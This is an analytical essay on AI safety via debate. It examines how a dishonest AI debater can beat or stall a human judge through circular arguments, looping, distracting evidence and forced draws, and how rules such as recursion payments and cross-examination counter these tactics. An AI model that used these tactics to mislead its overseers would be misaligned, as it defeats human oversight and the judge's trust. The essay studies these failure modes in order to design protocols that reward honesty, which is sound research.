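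The last round looks exactly like the first. The proponent writes that the diary is genuine because a genuine letter vouches for it. Nothing within that round is circular. The judge also receives the earlier rounds, but is told to focus mostly on the last one and use the others for context. A judge who skips to the end won't notice that the first and third rounds have the same topic, which is clear from reading all three. In August 2020, when Barnes was looking for people to play the dishonest debater and try to break the protocol, judges had five minutes to judge the final round.

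The wording of the objection also affects the verdict. If the opponent objects that the diary is a forgery, the judge has to choose between two claims for which the debate has produced no evidence. If the opponent objects that the only evidence for the letter is the diary, the judge can confirm this from the earlier rounds, and adding it to the claim makes the claim more accurate. An honest opponent has good reason to choose the second objection, since it is true whether or not the diary is a forgery, and an honest proponent could concede it.

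The rules don't specify which objection to take up next when several are challenged. Barnes and colleagues cautiously let the malicious debater choose. Suppose a dishonest proponent of S needs both A and P but wants to avoid discussing P. The proponent could object that the opponent has misread the ledger, wait for the opponent to challenge that objection, and then choose it for the next round. But the judge can read the ledger, so the proponent would lose on that objection. Choosing the topic helps a circular debater only if the honest argument contains something that the debaters can't resolve before the limit.

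### What the judge assumes at the bottom

Demski (2020), in *How should AI debate be judged?*, asked what a judge should do with claims that neither debater has established. Christiano replied that, with no rounds left, the judge should give their best guess. If a debater says "X because Y and Z", the judge shouldn't accept X unless Y, Z and the step from them to X are all self-evident. If rounds are left and neither debater challenges anything, the judge should assume that each debater could have defended every statement in the time remaining. Christiano thought that circular arguments wouldn't be very appealing under these instructions, because the judge would be very uncertain about the claims at the bottom and therefore about every claim that rests on them.

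The fixed point that the debate approaches depends on what the judge assumes in the last round. Suppose the opponent chooses which premise to question, and the judge accepts an argument in the last round only if they can check its premises. With a depth limit of 0, the proponent wins g and A, because A rests on a ledger page that the judge can read. With a limit of 1, the proponent also wins R. Higher limits add no more winning claims on this graph. Each extra round applies the support operator F once more to a set that started empty, so the set of winning claims grows towards the least fixed point.

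If the judge instead accepts any premise that they can't see is false, the proponent wins all six claims at every depth. Each extra round applies F to a set that started with all claims that aren't visibly false. On a finite graph, that set shrinks towards the greatest fixed point. Christiano's instruction for the last round favours the least fixed point, although he expected judges to express degrees of confidence rather than accept or reject.

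*Writeup* also tells the judge to assume that one debater is honest and to look for signs that the other is lying. This doesn't help much against a careful circular argument, because the proponent of P can say the same thing about the diary in every round without making a claim that the judge knows to be false.

### Cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination because dishonest debaters were exploiting ambiguous language. In the debate about primes, for example, the dishonest debater claims that there are two primes between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, the claim is true, but the debater has already counted 5 in the lower half of the interval, so the total doesn't follow. If "between" excludes 5, the total follows but the claim is false. The dishonest debater would like to choose the meaning after hearing which part the honest debater attacks.

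The copies used in cross-examination prevent this, because each copy dates from the moment the debater made the statement and has no information about which part of the argument was later attacked. The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters. The honest debater may ask the question perhaps ten times and show the judge the most useful answer.

In the argument for the diary, the proponent means the same thing by "genuine" each time, and the copies can all give the same answers. So cross-examination doesn't force a contradiction, but it can reveal a circle early. After the proponent says only "P because Q", the opponent can ask a copy what shows that the letter is genuine. If the copy says the diary mentions it, the opponent quotes the answer, and the judge sees the whole circle in one round without any recursion. The rules also allow questions about earlier answers, so an opponent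 can follow a longer circle.

A dishonest copy might avoid mentioning the diary and say that the letter's paper is the right age. If the judge can test the paper, the debate can move to that claim, and the circle no longer matters. If different copies give conflicting answers, the opponent can show the judge the conflict. But if every answer introduces another claim that the judge can't check, the circle becomes an infinite regress, which more questions won't end.

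Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. They illustrate this with a very long computation whose intermediate states are too large to describe to the judge. The debaters repeatedly halve the stretch of time in dispute until they disagree about one step, while the copies commit the dishonest debater to the details of each state. In the example of the diary and the letter, the debaters have no similar sequence to halve.

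A debate may end in a draw even when a circular argument has been exposed. A draw is better than a loss for a debater defending a false answer. Barnes and colleagues are concerned that a dishonest debater might delay or confuse the debate to force a draw, and that cross-examination might introduce new ways of doing this.

### Paying to go deeper

A commenter in the market-making thread suggested a scoring penalty to deal with circular arguments. The judge trusts a claim only if both debaters agree on it, and a debater who wants to recurse gives up some of their score. A debater who keeps recursing without reaching a checkable claim ends up losing.

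Suppose, for illustration, that a verdict gives the winner 10 points and takes 10 from the loser. Each recursion takes 1 point from the debater it is counted against, and a debate without a verdict gives neither debater any points. The depth limit is 4.

| First debater's support | Second debater's support | What they do | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| finite, two steps | none | the first pays twice and the judge checks the end | 8 and −10 |
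| finite, two steps | circular or endless | the first pays twice and the judge checks the end | 8 and −10 |
| circular or endless | none | neither pays | 0 and 0 |
| circular or endless | none | the first pays until the limit | −4 and 0 |
| circular | none | the second pays twice to display the circle | 0 and −2 |
| circular | circular | neither pays | 0 and 0 |

The commenter claimed that an answer supported only by an infinite tree would lose to an answer with a finite tree and draw with an unsupported answer. The table supports this claim and shows the same results for circular support. Against an unsupported answer, a debater with a circular argument can either spend points and lose them or spend none and draw, so a draw is the best result. In the debate over 2 + 2, the honest debater spends points twice to get from 2 + 2 = 4 to 2 + 0 = 2, and the debater defending 5 has only an endless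 chain, which cannot counter this.

Another participant objected that the honest debater would have to recurse to show the circle, so deducting points for recursion would penalize honesty. In the table, recursing loses the honest debater 2 points and gains nothing. The commenter replied that the honest debater can simply give a different answer and refuse to recurse, without showing the circle. The judge then sees two unsupported answers and trusts neither, unless the circular debater starts recursing, which only lowers that debater's own score.

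The other participant then asked how the judge should decide if the debaters disagree and neither pays. The answer was that the judge ignores claims with only circular support, and that an honest debater with a good argument will pay to present it. This answer is sound when a good argument exists. But if one historian calls the diary genuine, another calls it a forgery and neither has independent evidence, the judge can't reach a verdict. That result is fair on the evidence but is a poor training signal, because a model scores 0 whether it asserts that the diary is genuine or admits that nobody can tell.

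The payment rule also requires the opponent to be selective about what to dispute. Whoever spends the points chooses where the debate goes, so a proponent of S would like to spend them on A, which the judge can verify through the ledger. If the verdict on the last round decided the debate, the proponent would win S without discussing the diary. The opponent can prevent this by agreeing to A and disputing only P. The debaters then have no disagreement about A to resolve, and the proponent has to spend points on the circle or stop.

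### The published version of the payment

The rules in *Writeup* include a depth limit but no payment. Barnes and Christiano introduced "recursion payments" in *Debate update* (December 2020) to solve a problem they call looping. If a coin flip decides which debater chooses the next topic, the dishonest debater can ask the same question again whenever the coin allows, and the debate may never reach a point that the judge understands.

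The honest proponent of R needs two choices in a row, one to move to A and one to move to g. The dishonest debater can prolong the debate by using every choice to return to the question of whether the merchant was in Lisbon, in which case the honest debater needs six rounds on average. For an argument with r steps, the average is 2ʳ⁺¹ − 2 rounds, which is 2,046 when r is 10.

Under the published rule, both debaters say at the end of each round whether they would give up a small part of their score to recurse. If neither would, the debate ends. If only one would, that debater loses those points and chooses the topic. If both would, the choice goes to one of them at random.

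In a debate with no depth limit, this makes looping pointless. With the illustrative scores, a dishonest debater who keeps returning to the first question is penalized for three of the six rounds on average and still loses, ending on −13 instead of −10. With a depth limit, the honest debater gets two choices in a row in only 8 of the 16 equally likely outcomes of four coin flips. The dishonest debater therefore avoids the verdict half the time, with penalties averaging about 1.7 points, and expects −6.7 instead of −10. The honest debater expects 3.3 instead of 8. The finite argument still wins on average, but delaying improves the dishonest debater's expected score.

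Raising the fee wouldn't fix this. With a fee above 5, an honest debater making the two-step argument would lose more points in fees than the verdict is worth. Yet in the last round, a dishonest debater who is about to lose 10 points would accept any fee below 10 for an even chance of changing the subject.

Returning to the original question after a diversion might help. In a July 2020 reply to Demski's post, Christiano contrasted the 2019 rules, under which only the debate about the sub-claim counts, with newer rules that the team hadn't yet published. Under the newer rules, the debaters return to the original claim and can make new arguments, and a debater who made an untenable claim eventually receives a penalty. The honest debater could then try again to present the ledger, if there was time.

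The update also has a rule that could settle some stalemates. Every argument comes with an extra question about which answer is better, given everything said in that round. Barnes and Christiano added it for arguments that are misleading overall even though each claim in them is true. An opponent whose answer is "the evidence doesn't settle it" could take one penalty to reach that question and argue there that the letter adds nothing to the diary. If the judge agreed, the opponent would score 9 instead of 0.

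Barnes and Christiano list looping among the problems they had solved, but the update does not report win rates with and without payments. The problem they could not solve was obfuscated arguments.

### Graphs that can't contain a circle

Another approach rules out circular arguments before the debate begins. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes CHAL, a system in which several language-model agents debate questions where better reasoning could overturn any position. Each agent stores its beliefs in an acyclic graph. Definitions support assumptions and evidence, which support claims. Claims can support other claims, and all the claims together support a thesis.

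Each definition, assumption, piece of evidence and claim has a strength between 0 and 1. Nothing can be stronger than its weakest support, and a claim with no support can't exceed a fixed cap. In this graph the historian may draw an arrow from the diary to the letter or from the letter to the diary, but not both. If the claim about the diary rests on the claim about the letter, the claim about the letter has no support. If the cap is 0.3, neither claim can be stronger than 0.3. Reversing the arrow gives the same result. If the graph allowed both arrows, each claim would have support and both could have strength 1, since neither would be stronger than the other.

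In the default setting, the strength of a thesis that rests on n claims is the sum of their strengths divided by n + 1. For example, if the thesis that the merchant traded in Lisbon rests on A with strength 0.9 and R with strength 0.8, its strength is 1.7/3, or about 0.57. Adding P at 0.3 lowers this to 2.0/4 = 0.5. A new claim raises the thesis's strength only if the claim is stronger than the thesis already is. If an agent has only capped claims, its thesis will stay below 0.3 no matter how many it adds.

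But the agent can avoid the cap by entering the letter's authenticity as an assumption and supporting it with a definition of "genuine". The assumption then has support, so the agent may give it a high strength. Giovannelli and Kent rely on the other agents to attack inflated strengths. In an acyclic graph, every chain of support must end, but it may end at an assumption that nobody has checked. Opponents can at least see that assumption and question it directly.

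Acyclic graphs also exclude some sound reasoning. The claims that the lift never reaches B from O, C or M support one another, and an acyclic graph can't represent mutual support. The proponent would have to replace them with one claim about the whole set of states. If two findings bear on each other, somebody has to choose a direction for the arrow between them, and that choice can lose a grounded claim. Suppose A rests on the ledger or on R, and R rests on A or on the diary. Removing A's dependence on R loses nothing, but removing R's dependence on A leaves R with only the diary.

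The restriction applies to each agent's graph separately, so two agents could each enter the other's claim as evidence. Both graphs would be acyclic even though the claims support each other in a circle. Giovannelli and Kent's experiments vary the agents' and the adjudicator's values, so they don't test whether this happens.

### Which claims each set of rules accepts

A finite acyclic graph has exactly one fixed point, so accepting the least fixed point gives the same result as accepting the greatest. Deleting arrows from a graph with circles can shrink its least fixed point but never enlarge it. Carefully chosen deletions preserve all of it, since each grounded claim needs only one ranked argument. The other rules leave the circles in place, so they need a way to evaluate them.

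| Rules | The diary and the letter | The endless argument for 2 + 2 = 5 | Claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-path transcript | lose if the judge penalizes repetition | has no repetition to expose | depends on the judge |
| Objections and a depth limit | depend on how the judge treats the last premise | depends on the same thing | towards the least fixed point if the judge distrusts unchecked premises, towards the greatest if not |
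| Payment | draw with an unsupported rival | loses to the finite argument for 4 | the least fixed point, with the circles undecided |
| Acyclic graph | only one may support the other | must stop at an unsupported sum | the single fixed point of the remaining graph |

The payment rule comes closest to the graph game in which endless play is a draw. A debater who has a finite argument for a claim, or against one such as the false watermark, will pay to present it, assuming the depth limit leaves enough time and the fees are less than the verdict is worth. The stated-rank rule accepts the same claims but also has the debater state at the start how long the argument can take.

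But deducting points for recursion still needs Christiano's instruction about the last round. The table of scores assumed that a debate still stuck in the circle at the depth limit would end without a verdict. If the judge instead finds the last round plausible and rules for the diary, the proponent loses 4 points for recursion and wins 10, for a net gain of 6.

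## Whether honesty is the only equilibrium when every argument can be answered

The debate rules discussed so far try to reduce a dispute to a claim the judge can check. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski looks for a reason to trust debate that doesn't depend on this. He assumes that somebody can always explain what is wrong with a bad argument, and tries to design a score that makes debaters prefer honest arguments. Rohin Shah, who had proposed the strong and weak versions of the factored cognition hypothesis in the comments, disputed much of the reasoning. Both gave up some of their claims.

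If honesty is only one of several equilibria, training could settle on another. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore counts a protocol as successful only if the first debater answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium. Demski and Shah argue informally and don't prove a theorem about every equilibrium. The small numerical cases below apply their arguments to invented debates.

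### What Demski assumes about defeaters

Demski's first assumption comes from Stuart Armstrong's *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (2019), which imagines a world that is terrible by human standards but may look very attractive. Armstrong argues that because human values come from humans, it is hard to see how a world could violate them in a way that nobody could summarize for us. Demski applies this to advice from an AI system and assumes that any bad proposal has a defeater, a counterargument that the judge finds decisive as long as nobody answers it.

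An AI system trained only to produce defeaters would learn to argue persuasively against good proposals too. Demski therefore assumes that every bad defeater has a defeater, at every level of the debate. In the comments he states more exactly that a dishonest argument always has an honest defeater and that an honest argument never has one. An honest argument may still have a dishonest defeater. By "dishonest" he means manipulative, so the argument looks valid at first but has something wrong with it.

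Demski gives the example of a judge who approves any travel route that an AI system calls "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking its length, but who corrects the mistake once somebody explains it. A commenter objects that Armstrong's hypothesis guarantees only that somebody can describe the flaw in simple terms. To correct the mistake, the judge must also see that the description fits the argument. For example, anyone can understand the objection that line 4,000 of a proof contradicts line 12, but confirming it may be difficult.

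### When it pays to refute

In Demski's game, one debater makes a proposal. The two debaters then take turns until neither has more to say or the debate stops at random. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement would defeat the previous one if nobody answered the new statement. If so, the speaker gains 1 point and the other debater loses 2. A concession or an unconvincing statement scores 0.

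In Demski's example, a person asks how to spend a $100 bill they found. The first AI system recommends a kitten. The second objects that the person's next apartment might not allow pets, and recommends donuts for the office. This convinces the judge, so the scores are −2 and 1. The first system replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts. The judge agrees, the second system concedes, and both finish with −1. If the second system had conceded immediately, both would have finished with 0.

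Suppose a debater has a statement that the judge will find decisive, and let q be the probability that the opponent then defeats it. Making the statement scores 1 − 2q on average and conceding scores 0, so refuting pays when q is less than 1/2. The debater might get another chance to reply, but this doesn't change the threshold if q is the same each time. If V is the expected score from refuting, and V is positive, then

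V = 1 + q(V − 2), so V = (1 − 2q)/(1 − q),

which is positive only when q is below 1/2.

The calculation so far ignores the chance that the debate ends early. Suppose the opponent certainly has an answer, but the debate stops with probability p before they can give it. Then q = 1 − p, and the refutation scores 2p − 1 on average, which is a loss whenever the debate is more likely to continue than to stop. If the penalty were 1 instead of 2, the same refutation would score p on average, so a beaten debater could always expect to gain by lying and hoping the debate ends before the opponent answers. This is why Demski makes the penalty larger than the reward.

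The score rewards honesty if lies are hard enough to defend. Suppose debaters can answer a lie with the truth 90% of the time, but can answer the truth with a convincing lie only 30% of the time. A dishonest refutation then scores −0.8 on average, and an honest one at least 0.4. Demski estimates that lying has to be more than twice as hard as telling the truth for honesty to be rewarded. For a general argument, this would have to hold even for the easiest lie and the hardest true refutation.

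Suppose a liar can answer an honest refutation 60% of the time. If honest debaters refute every lie, a liar who answers back can expect −0.8, so the liar concedes and honest debaters can refute safely. But if liars always answer back, an honest refutation scores −0.2 on average, so honest debaters keep quiet and lies go unchallenged. Both patterns are equilibria. Shah raised this problem, noting that the first debater could lie and the second would concede for fear of the reply. Demski called this "really bad" and accepted that the chance of a dishonest reply has to be below 50% in every case.

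### Whether the scores should add up to zero

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a zero-sum game. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, a forum post by Vojtěch Kovařík, argues that debate could fail if it isn't zero-sum. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw in the opponent's argument that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but would have a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should mention the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but should keep quiet if both debaters lose when the judge is confused. Kovařík worries more generally that debaters could increase their combined reward by ignoring each other's mistakes.

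This worry applies to Demski's game, where each successful refutation lowers the combined score by 1. He compares it to a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player can gain 1 point by making the other lose 2, though in his game the debaters take turns and may resign. Even when both debaters are honest, they concede as soon as they can, so they get little practice at exposing lies.

Demski saw one advantage in letting both debaters be honest. Suppose developers had a tool that could detect when a model was planning to deceive them. In a zero-sum debate, the second debater is supposed to find a plausible lie once the first has given the best answer, so penalizing deception might stop training from making progress. In Demski's game, developers could penalize deception in both debaters.

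After the discussion with Shah, Demski added a note to the post in which he conceded that he had given little reason to prefer a score that isn't zero-sum. He had wanted his score to stop a dishonest debater from arguing forever. But if a dishonest debater always has another convincing reply, the judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one under his score either. If convincing lies are hard to find, something else should already stop the liar from continuing.

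### Shah's argument from a finite tree

Shah also argued that an honest first debater with a finite tree wins any debate of unlimited length, because the opponent has to dispute one sub-answer after another until the debate reaches a leaf that the judge can verify. If the tree has depth d, this takes at most d disputes. This argument for zero-sum debate assumes the weak version of factored cognition and a judge who never accepts a wrong answer when all the sub-answers are right.

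Honesty is an equilibrium strategy for the first debater because it always wins. If both debaters answer at the same time, then by a similar argument, an honest debater has at least an even chance of winning. Neither debater can guarantee more than that, because the game is symmetric and zero-sum.

The proof doesn't rule out other equilibria, because it doesn't specify what happens when the first debater lies and never reaches a leaf. Suppose the first debater defends 2 + 2 = 5 with an endless chain of false sums, and the opponent keeps disputing them. If an endless debate is a draw or a loss for the first debater, lying does worse than telling the truth and no equilibrium includes it. If it counts as a win, lying and honesty are both equilibrium strategies.

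For a debate limited to N steps, the correct answer to every question would need to have a tree of depth at most N. Shah thinks this is presumably not the case.

Shah first suggested that Demski's assumptions about defeaters already supply the tree. To justify an answer A, one names its best defeater B, then the best defeater C of B, and then justifies C in the same way, until nothing defeats the last argument. Demski objected that a correct answer need not have any argument in its favor. Suppose Plato ate fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, but no evidence of this survives. An opponent can defeat "fish" by pointing out that nobody has supported it. Shah replied that the honest answer is either "nobody can tell" or a guess based on what ancient Greeks usually ate, and that an opponent who disputes this will not do better.

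Demski then gave a second example, a PSPACE problem. HCH could compute the answer, but a debater advocating that answer might be unable to give the judge enough reason to accept it. Shah eventually agreed that assumptions about defeaters don't imply the weak version of factored cognition.

### When the opponent has a rival argument

Shah's proof requires the opponent to dispute part of the honest debater's argument. Demski objected that the opponent could offer a rival argument instead, such as the endless one for 2 + 2 = 5. Shah preferred the 2019 debate rules, in which the debaters object to parts of each other's arguments. But Demski pointed out that these rules let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue, who would choose one that leads back into the endless argument.

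Shah thought that a debater who can't find fault with the opponent's argument has more or less admitted that it is correct. Demski disagreed, because the debater can claim that the opponent's argument is complex and has a contradiction hidden deep inside it. Shah then suggested that the rules could require the debaters to explore both arguments in parallel, which would only double the work. Demski agreed that this wouldn't be hard to arrange.

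In the debate over 2 + 2, the honest argument reaches 2 + 0 = 2 in two steps, and the judge can check that equation. The rival argument reaches 2 + 4 = 7 in two steps. After these four steps, the judge has one finished argument and one unfinished one, and can decide that the answer is 4 if unfinished arguments don't count.

The judge's work stays at double only if neither debater can introduce further rivals. If a debater could offer a new rival argument at every step and the judge had to explore both, a debate ten steps deep would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. Parallel exploration also doesn't help when two historians each defend their view of the diary with a circular argument, since neither argument finishes.

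### Three cases

Shah also gave an argument that doesn't need a tree. A dishonest statement always has an honest defeater, so an honest debater can always reply to a lie. Whether this makes honesty the only equilibrium depends on how long lines of argument last.

- If every line of argument ends before the debate does, the honest debater has the last word. Honesty always wins and is the only equilibrium.
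- If every argument has a defeater, lines of argument never end. Honesty is an equilibrium, but so is dishonesty.
- If most lines of argument end quickly but some never end, honesty usually does better, though a debater can sometimes replace it with a dishonest strategy that does equally well.

In the terms of argumentation theory, the grounded extension is empty when every argument has a defeater.

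Demski was not sure that honesty is an equilibrium when arguments never end. A debater who has run out of honest replies can continue with dishonest ones, and an even chance of having the last word is better than a certain loss. Shah answered that this applies only to the second debater. The first debater can still be honest, and developers can still use its answer.

Demski accepted this but thought the equilibrium was weak, because the second debater has no reason to prefer conceding to lying. A debater that lies only when it would otherwise have to concede does no worse against perfect opponents and does better whenever an opponent fails to find the honest reply, so training could favor it.

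### Why no score can separate honest and dishonest debaters

Shah goes further and claims that if every argument has a defeater, no score based on the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium. The debaters can see that every statement has an answer, and they can't learn from anything else in the game which statements are honest.

Three assumptions make this precise. First, every argument, honest or dishonest, has a defeater that both debaters can find without effort. Second, the score depends only on whether each statement defeats the one before it. Third, neither the judge nor the developers have any other information about which arguments are honest.

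Under these assumptions, a debater effectively has only two choices at each turn: to defeat the last statement or to let it stand. Debaters can play any equilibrium of this simpler two-choice game after a true or false opening, and with any defeaters, because the choice of statement doesn't affect the score. No debater gains by deviating in the full game, because every deviation there corresponds to one in the simpler game. So each equilibrium of the simpler game has a version in the full game that begins with a false statement.

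A graph with two arguments that attack each other, t (true) and f (false), is enough to test this. It meets Demski's assumptions, because f has an honest defeater and t has none. Suppose the debate continues after each turn with probability 0.9, the first debater answers every refutation, and the second never refutes anything. Under Demski's scoring, the second has no reason to change, because a refutation would gain 1 point and then lose 2 with probability 0.9, for an average of −0.8. The first has no reason to change either, because the second never answers back. Both debaters score 0 whether the first opens with t or with f.

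A zero-sum score that rewards the last speaker has the same flaw. Neither debater would ever concede, and the first would win with probability

0.1 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.1/0.19,

or about 53%, again with either opening.

If we add a true argument u that attacks f and that nothing attacks, every equilibrium now begins with a true statement. A first debater who opens with f loses 2 points under Demski's score, because the second can safely answer with u. A first debater who opens with t scores 0, because the second won't answer with f. The second would expect −0.8 from that answer, since the first could defeat it with u. Shah therefore says that good arguments must at least sometimes have no defeater, unless developers can tell the AI system in some other way which arguments are good.

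### Scores that depend on something else

A score might use information that Shah's argument leaves out, such as how many arguments each debater had available. Heckett (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, considers a politician who asks two economists whether raising the minimum wage increases economic productivity. Both economists know every past increase, but the politician doesn't have time to study them all. An economist whose view fits more of the past increases has more flexibility in answering, and the politician can set up a game to measure this flexibility.

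In the graph with only t and f, each argument has one defeater, so the judge can't choose between them by counting defeaters. If f had five defeaters and t had one, the judge could use the difference to favor t. But this helps only if the truth has more arguments on its side. Heckett's economists choose from real cases, while debaters who can write anything may be able to invent as many arguments as they need. A commenter on Demski's post suspects that there are fewer truths than lies, which would give the liar more choice.

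A judge who can't verify anything may do best to ignore the debate. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) compares competitive debate to cheap talk, game theorists' term for messages that can be sent without penalty. Cheap talk has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information because the sender wants to persuade rather than inform. The paper proves that, in its model, the lowest error rate a judge can guarantee across all equilibria of a zero-sum debate is the same as with no debate. If a judge already knows that both t and f have an answer, hearing those answers doesn't help the judge decide.

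Protocols with stronger guarantees avoid this by assuming that disputes can be decomposed suitably. Li's guarantee that honesty is a dominant strategy holds for each question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over questions. In prover-estimator debate, the winning reply to a dishonest debater may also depend on the dishonest strategy in a complicated way. Li's result requires a stable decomposition, which t and f don't have, so it doesn't contradict Shah's argument.

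### The hope that honest replies are easier to find

Demski thought it safest to assume that every claim has a convincing counterargument somewhere among all possible strings of text. He and Shah agreed that, in that case, nothing would distinguish an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one for sufficiently capable debaters. They also agreed that training might still favor honesty if convincing counterarguments are easier to find when they are honest.

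Demski describes a model that is already honest and changes a little at each step of training. Its first lies would be clumsy, and its opponent would expose them. It would have to "invent the whole art of lying in one gradient descent step" to profit from lying. Shah accepted that one could use this reasoning to argue that debate will lead to honest behavior in practice. But Demski said that spelling out the argument had made him somewhat less confident in debate, because the argument relies on assumptions about training that would be hard to verify.

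In another exchange, Demski suggests aiming first for a weaker kind of honesty, which he calls a-honesty. A statement is a-honest if no single a-honest reply would make the judge stop believing it. A b-honest statement must survive a whole debate in which the replies are also b-honest. He expects a-honesty to be easier to train, because even slight pressure towards honest replies would discourage false openings, and fewer false openings would make honest replies more common. A judge who relied on a-honesty could accept a proposed travel route, since one reply can point out an error in it, but could not accept the result of a computation with exponentially many parts. Demski would then freeze the trained debaters, let them assist the judge, and train new debaters on harder questions.

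This hope is weaker for the diary and the letter because the dishonest reply is easy to find. A debater can defend the forged diary with just the two claims that support each other, without any skill at lying. Pointing out the circle is just as easy, but it defeats the argument only if the judge counts circular support against the debater who relies on it.

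## Length limits and the cost of exposing a circle

A circle of only two documents is easy to point out. But suppose the historian has twelve letters, L₁ to L₁₂. Each letter vouches for the one before it, and L₁ vouches for L₁₂. In a debate limited to eight steps, a proponent who starts by defending L₁ reaches only L₉, so the opponent has no repetition to quote and the transcript looks like the start of an ordinary chain of evidence.

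### Where the debate is cut

A length limit gives every debate a last move, so the judge can always reach a verdict. For the letters, though, the verdict depends on the limit. Each letter has only one argument in its favor, so a debate of N steps always ends N places further around the circle, and the judge decides about L₁ by guessing whether the letter there is genuine. Suppose L₉ looks genuine to the judge and L₁₀ looks suspicious. The proponent then wins with a limit of eight steps and loses with a limit of nine. If nobody mentions the repetition, longer limits don't settle the question either, because debates of 8, 20 and 32 steps all end at L₉.

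The verdict on a grounded claim like R, by contrast, is the same at every limit of two or more, because its proponent can reach the ledger in two steps. A designer could therefore rerun a debate with a different limit and distrust the verdict if it changes. An unchanged verdict may still be wrong, since a judge who finds all twelve letters plausible will rule for the proponent every time.

A debater who knows the limit can also place the most convincing letter where the debate will stop. Stopping at random would remove that advantage. But the proponent would still win three times in four if the debate were equally likely to stop at any of the twelve letters and the judge found nine of them plausible.

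When two historians only contradict each other, the length limit may decide who speaks last. Kovařík and Carey suggest a test for this in their model of feature debate. In the model, the debater who argues second can gain up to δ from the order of speaking, where δ is the width of the range of optimal answers, and the worst error among those answers is at least δ/2. So if reversing the order changes the scores a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. This test would detect the problem in the historians' debate but not in the debate about the twelve letters, where only the number of steps matters.

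### Three hopes from 2020

The commenter in the market-making thread who thought debaters could point out circles conceded that this fails when the circle is longer than the transcript. They gave three reasons for hope but admitted they had barely thought about the problem.

When neither side can refute the other, such a debate can end in the hoped-for stalemate only if the rules allow draws. If the judge has to pick a winner, the judge's guess decides the debate. Even when draws are allowed, a liar can benefit. Suppose the honest debater needs fifteen steps to prove that the letters are forged, but the limit is eight. The liar then gets a draw against an opponent who has a real proof, and training rewards both equally.

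The commenter also hoped that relatively short debates could resolve most of the questions people care about, and took this to be the point of the PSPACE analogy. The theorem behind that analogy covers questions that a short debate can settle, but it doesn't establish how many practical questions are like that.

*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) reports that when language models discuss a question and revise their answers, agreement typically settles within two or three rounds. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), a pair of models reached its best final accuracy, 79.7%, after a single round. One of the two did worse in longer discussions, mainly because it fell into "dead loops" and stopped making progress. But these models were cooperating, and they could agree early on a wrong answer. The results show that longer discussions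 added little, but they don't show that short ones settled the question.

Kovařík and Carey prove more exact results for feature debate. If the answer depends on at most N features, N rounds are enough, because either debater can reveal all of them. If it depends on N + 1 features, the error after N rounds can be as large as possible in the worst case, and 1/2 on average for some questions.

Short debates are more accurate when later details matter less. In a variant of the model, each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, and the i-th feature can change the answer by at most V/2ⁱ. After N rounds, the error is at most V/2^⌊√N⌋, where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. With 100 rounds, this is V/1,024. A debate about the merchant's total wealth might work like this if the debaters discussed his largest holdings first. The letters don't, because the twelfth letter in the circle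 matters as much as the second.

The last hope was that a circular debater would lose to an opponent who said early on that the debate couldn't be decided in the time allotted. This seems the most promising of the three, because the other debater can refute the statement by presenting an argument that finishes in time. A liar therefore can't use it to block a true claim that has a short proof. If no such argument exists, the statement is correct, even if the letters happen to be genuine. However, the rules must allow "undecided" as an answer and reward it. A format that assigns the debaters two opposing answers leaves no room for it. (Stated ranks would make the proponent commit to an estimate of the length before the debate starts.)

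Another participant didn't see why these considerations should make anyone optimistic rather than pessimistic. The commenter then retreated to the weaker claim that debate handles short circles better than amplification and market making do, and none of the problems above count against that claim.

### Stalling

A dishonest debater can also use up the available time without arguing in a circle. Kovařík and Carey call this "distracting evidence". Suppose the true answer to a question is 1 and the liar defends 0. Kovařík and Carey add two features, x and y, to the question, so that the answer becomes 0 if x is exactly 1, unless y is also 1. The judge expects each feature to be a random number between 0 and 1, so x has zero chance of being exactly 1 and the judge ignores the possibility. In fact, both features are 1. When the liar reveals x, the judge's estimate drops to 0, and the honest debater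 must use a turn to reveal y and bring the estimate back to 1.

Kovařík and Carey then make the repair depend on k features instead of one, so that each objection takes the honest debater k turns to answer. Suppose both debaters have twenty turns, and the liar knows five objections that each take five turns to answer. The liar can raise them all in five turns, but the honest debater would need twenty-five to reply. In the merchant's case, an objection might be that a man of his name appears in a burial register a year before the diary ends. The opponent can say this in one sentence, but the honest debater may need several documents to show that the register refers to somebody else.

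Extra time helps the honest debater against a limited number of distractions, since they can answer each one, but not against a circular argument, which never reaches a checkable claim however long the debate runs.

To counter stalling and similar tactics, Kovařík and Carey suggest testing whether the judge has learned anything from the debate, or holding a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly. They warn that the second debate may be harder to judge than the first.

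### What more rounds can achieve

Once the argument graph is written out, labelling it takes time linear in its size, as *Generalised Reachability Games Revisited* (2025) also notes for games in which one player tries to reach a target. But the graph can be enormous even when claims are short, because an alphabet of 30 characters allows more than 10¹⁴⁷ possible claims of 100 characters. Writing out the graph and labelling it therefore takes time exponential in the length of a claim, but it finds the winner even if the number of rounds is unlimited.

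In 1981 Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer proved that alternating polynomial space equals EXPTIME, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. Such games can therefore also settle every problem in EXPTIME. If a computation runs for 2ⁿ steps, the proponent claims that a certain memory cell holds a 1 at the end. What a cell holds depends only on that cell and its two neighbors one step earlier, so the proponent states what those three held, and the opponent disputes one of them. They repeat this back to the start of the computation, where the judge compares the disputed cell with the input. Each claim is short because it contains only a cell, a time and a symbol, but the debate takes 2ⁿ rounds.

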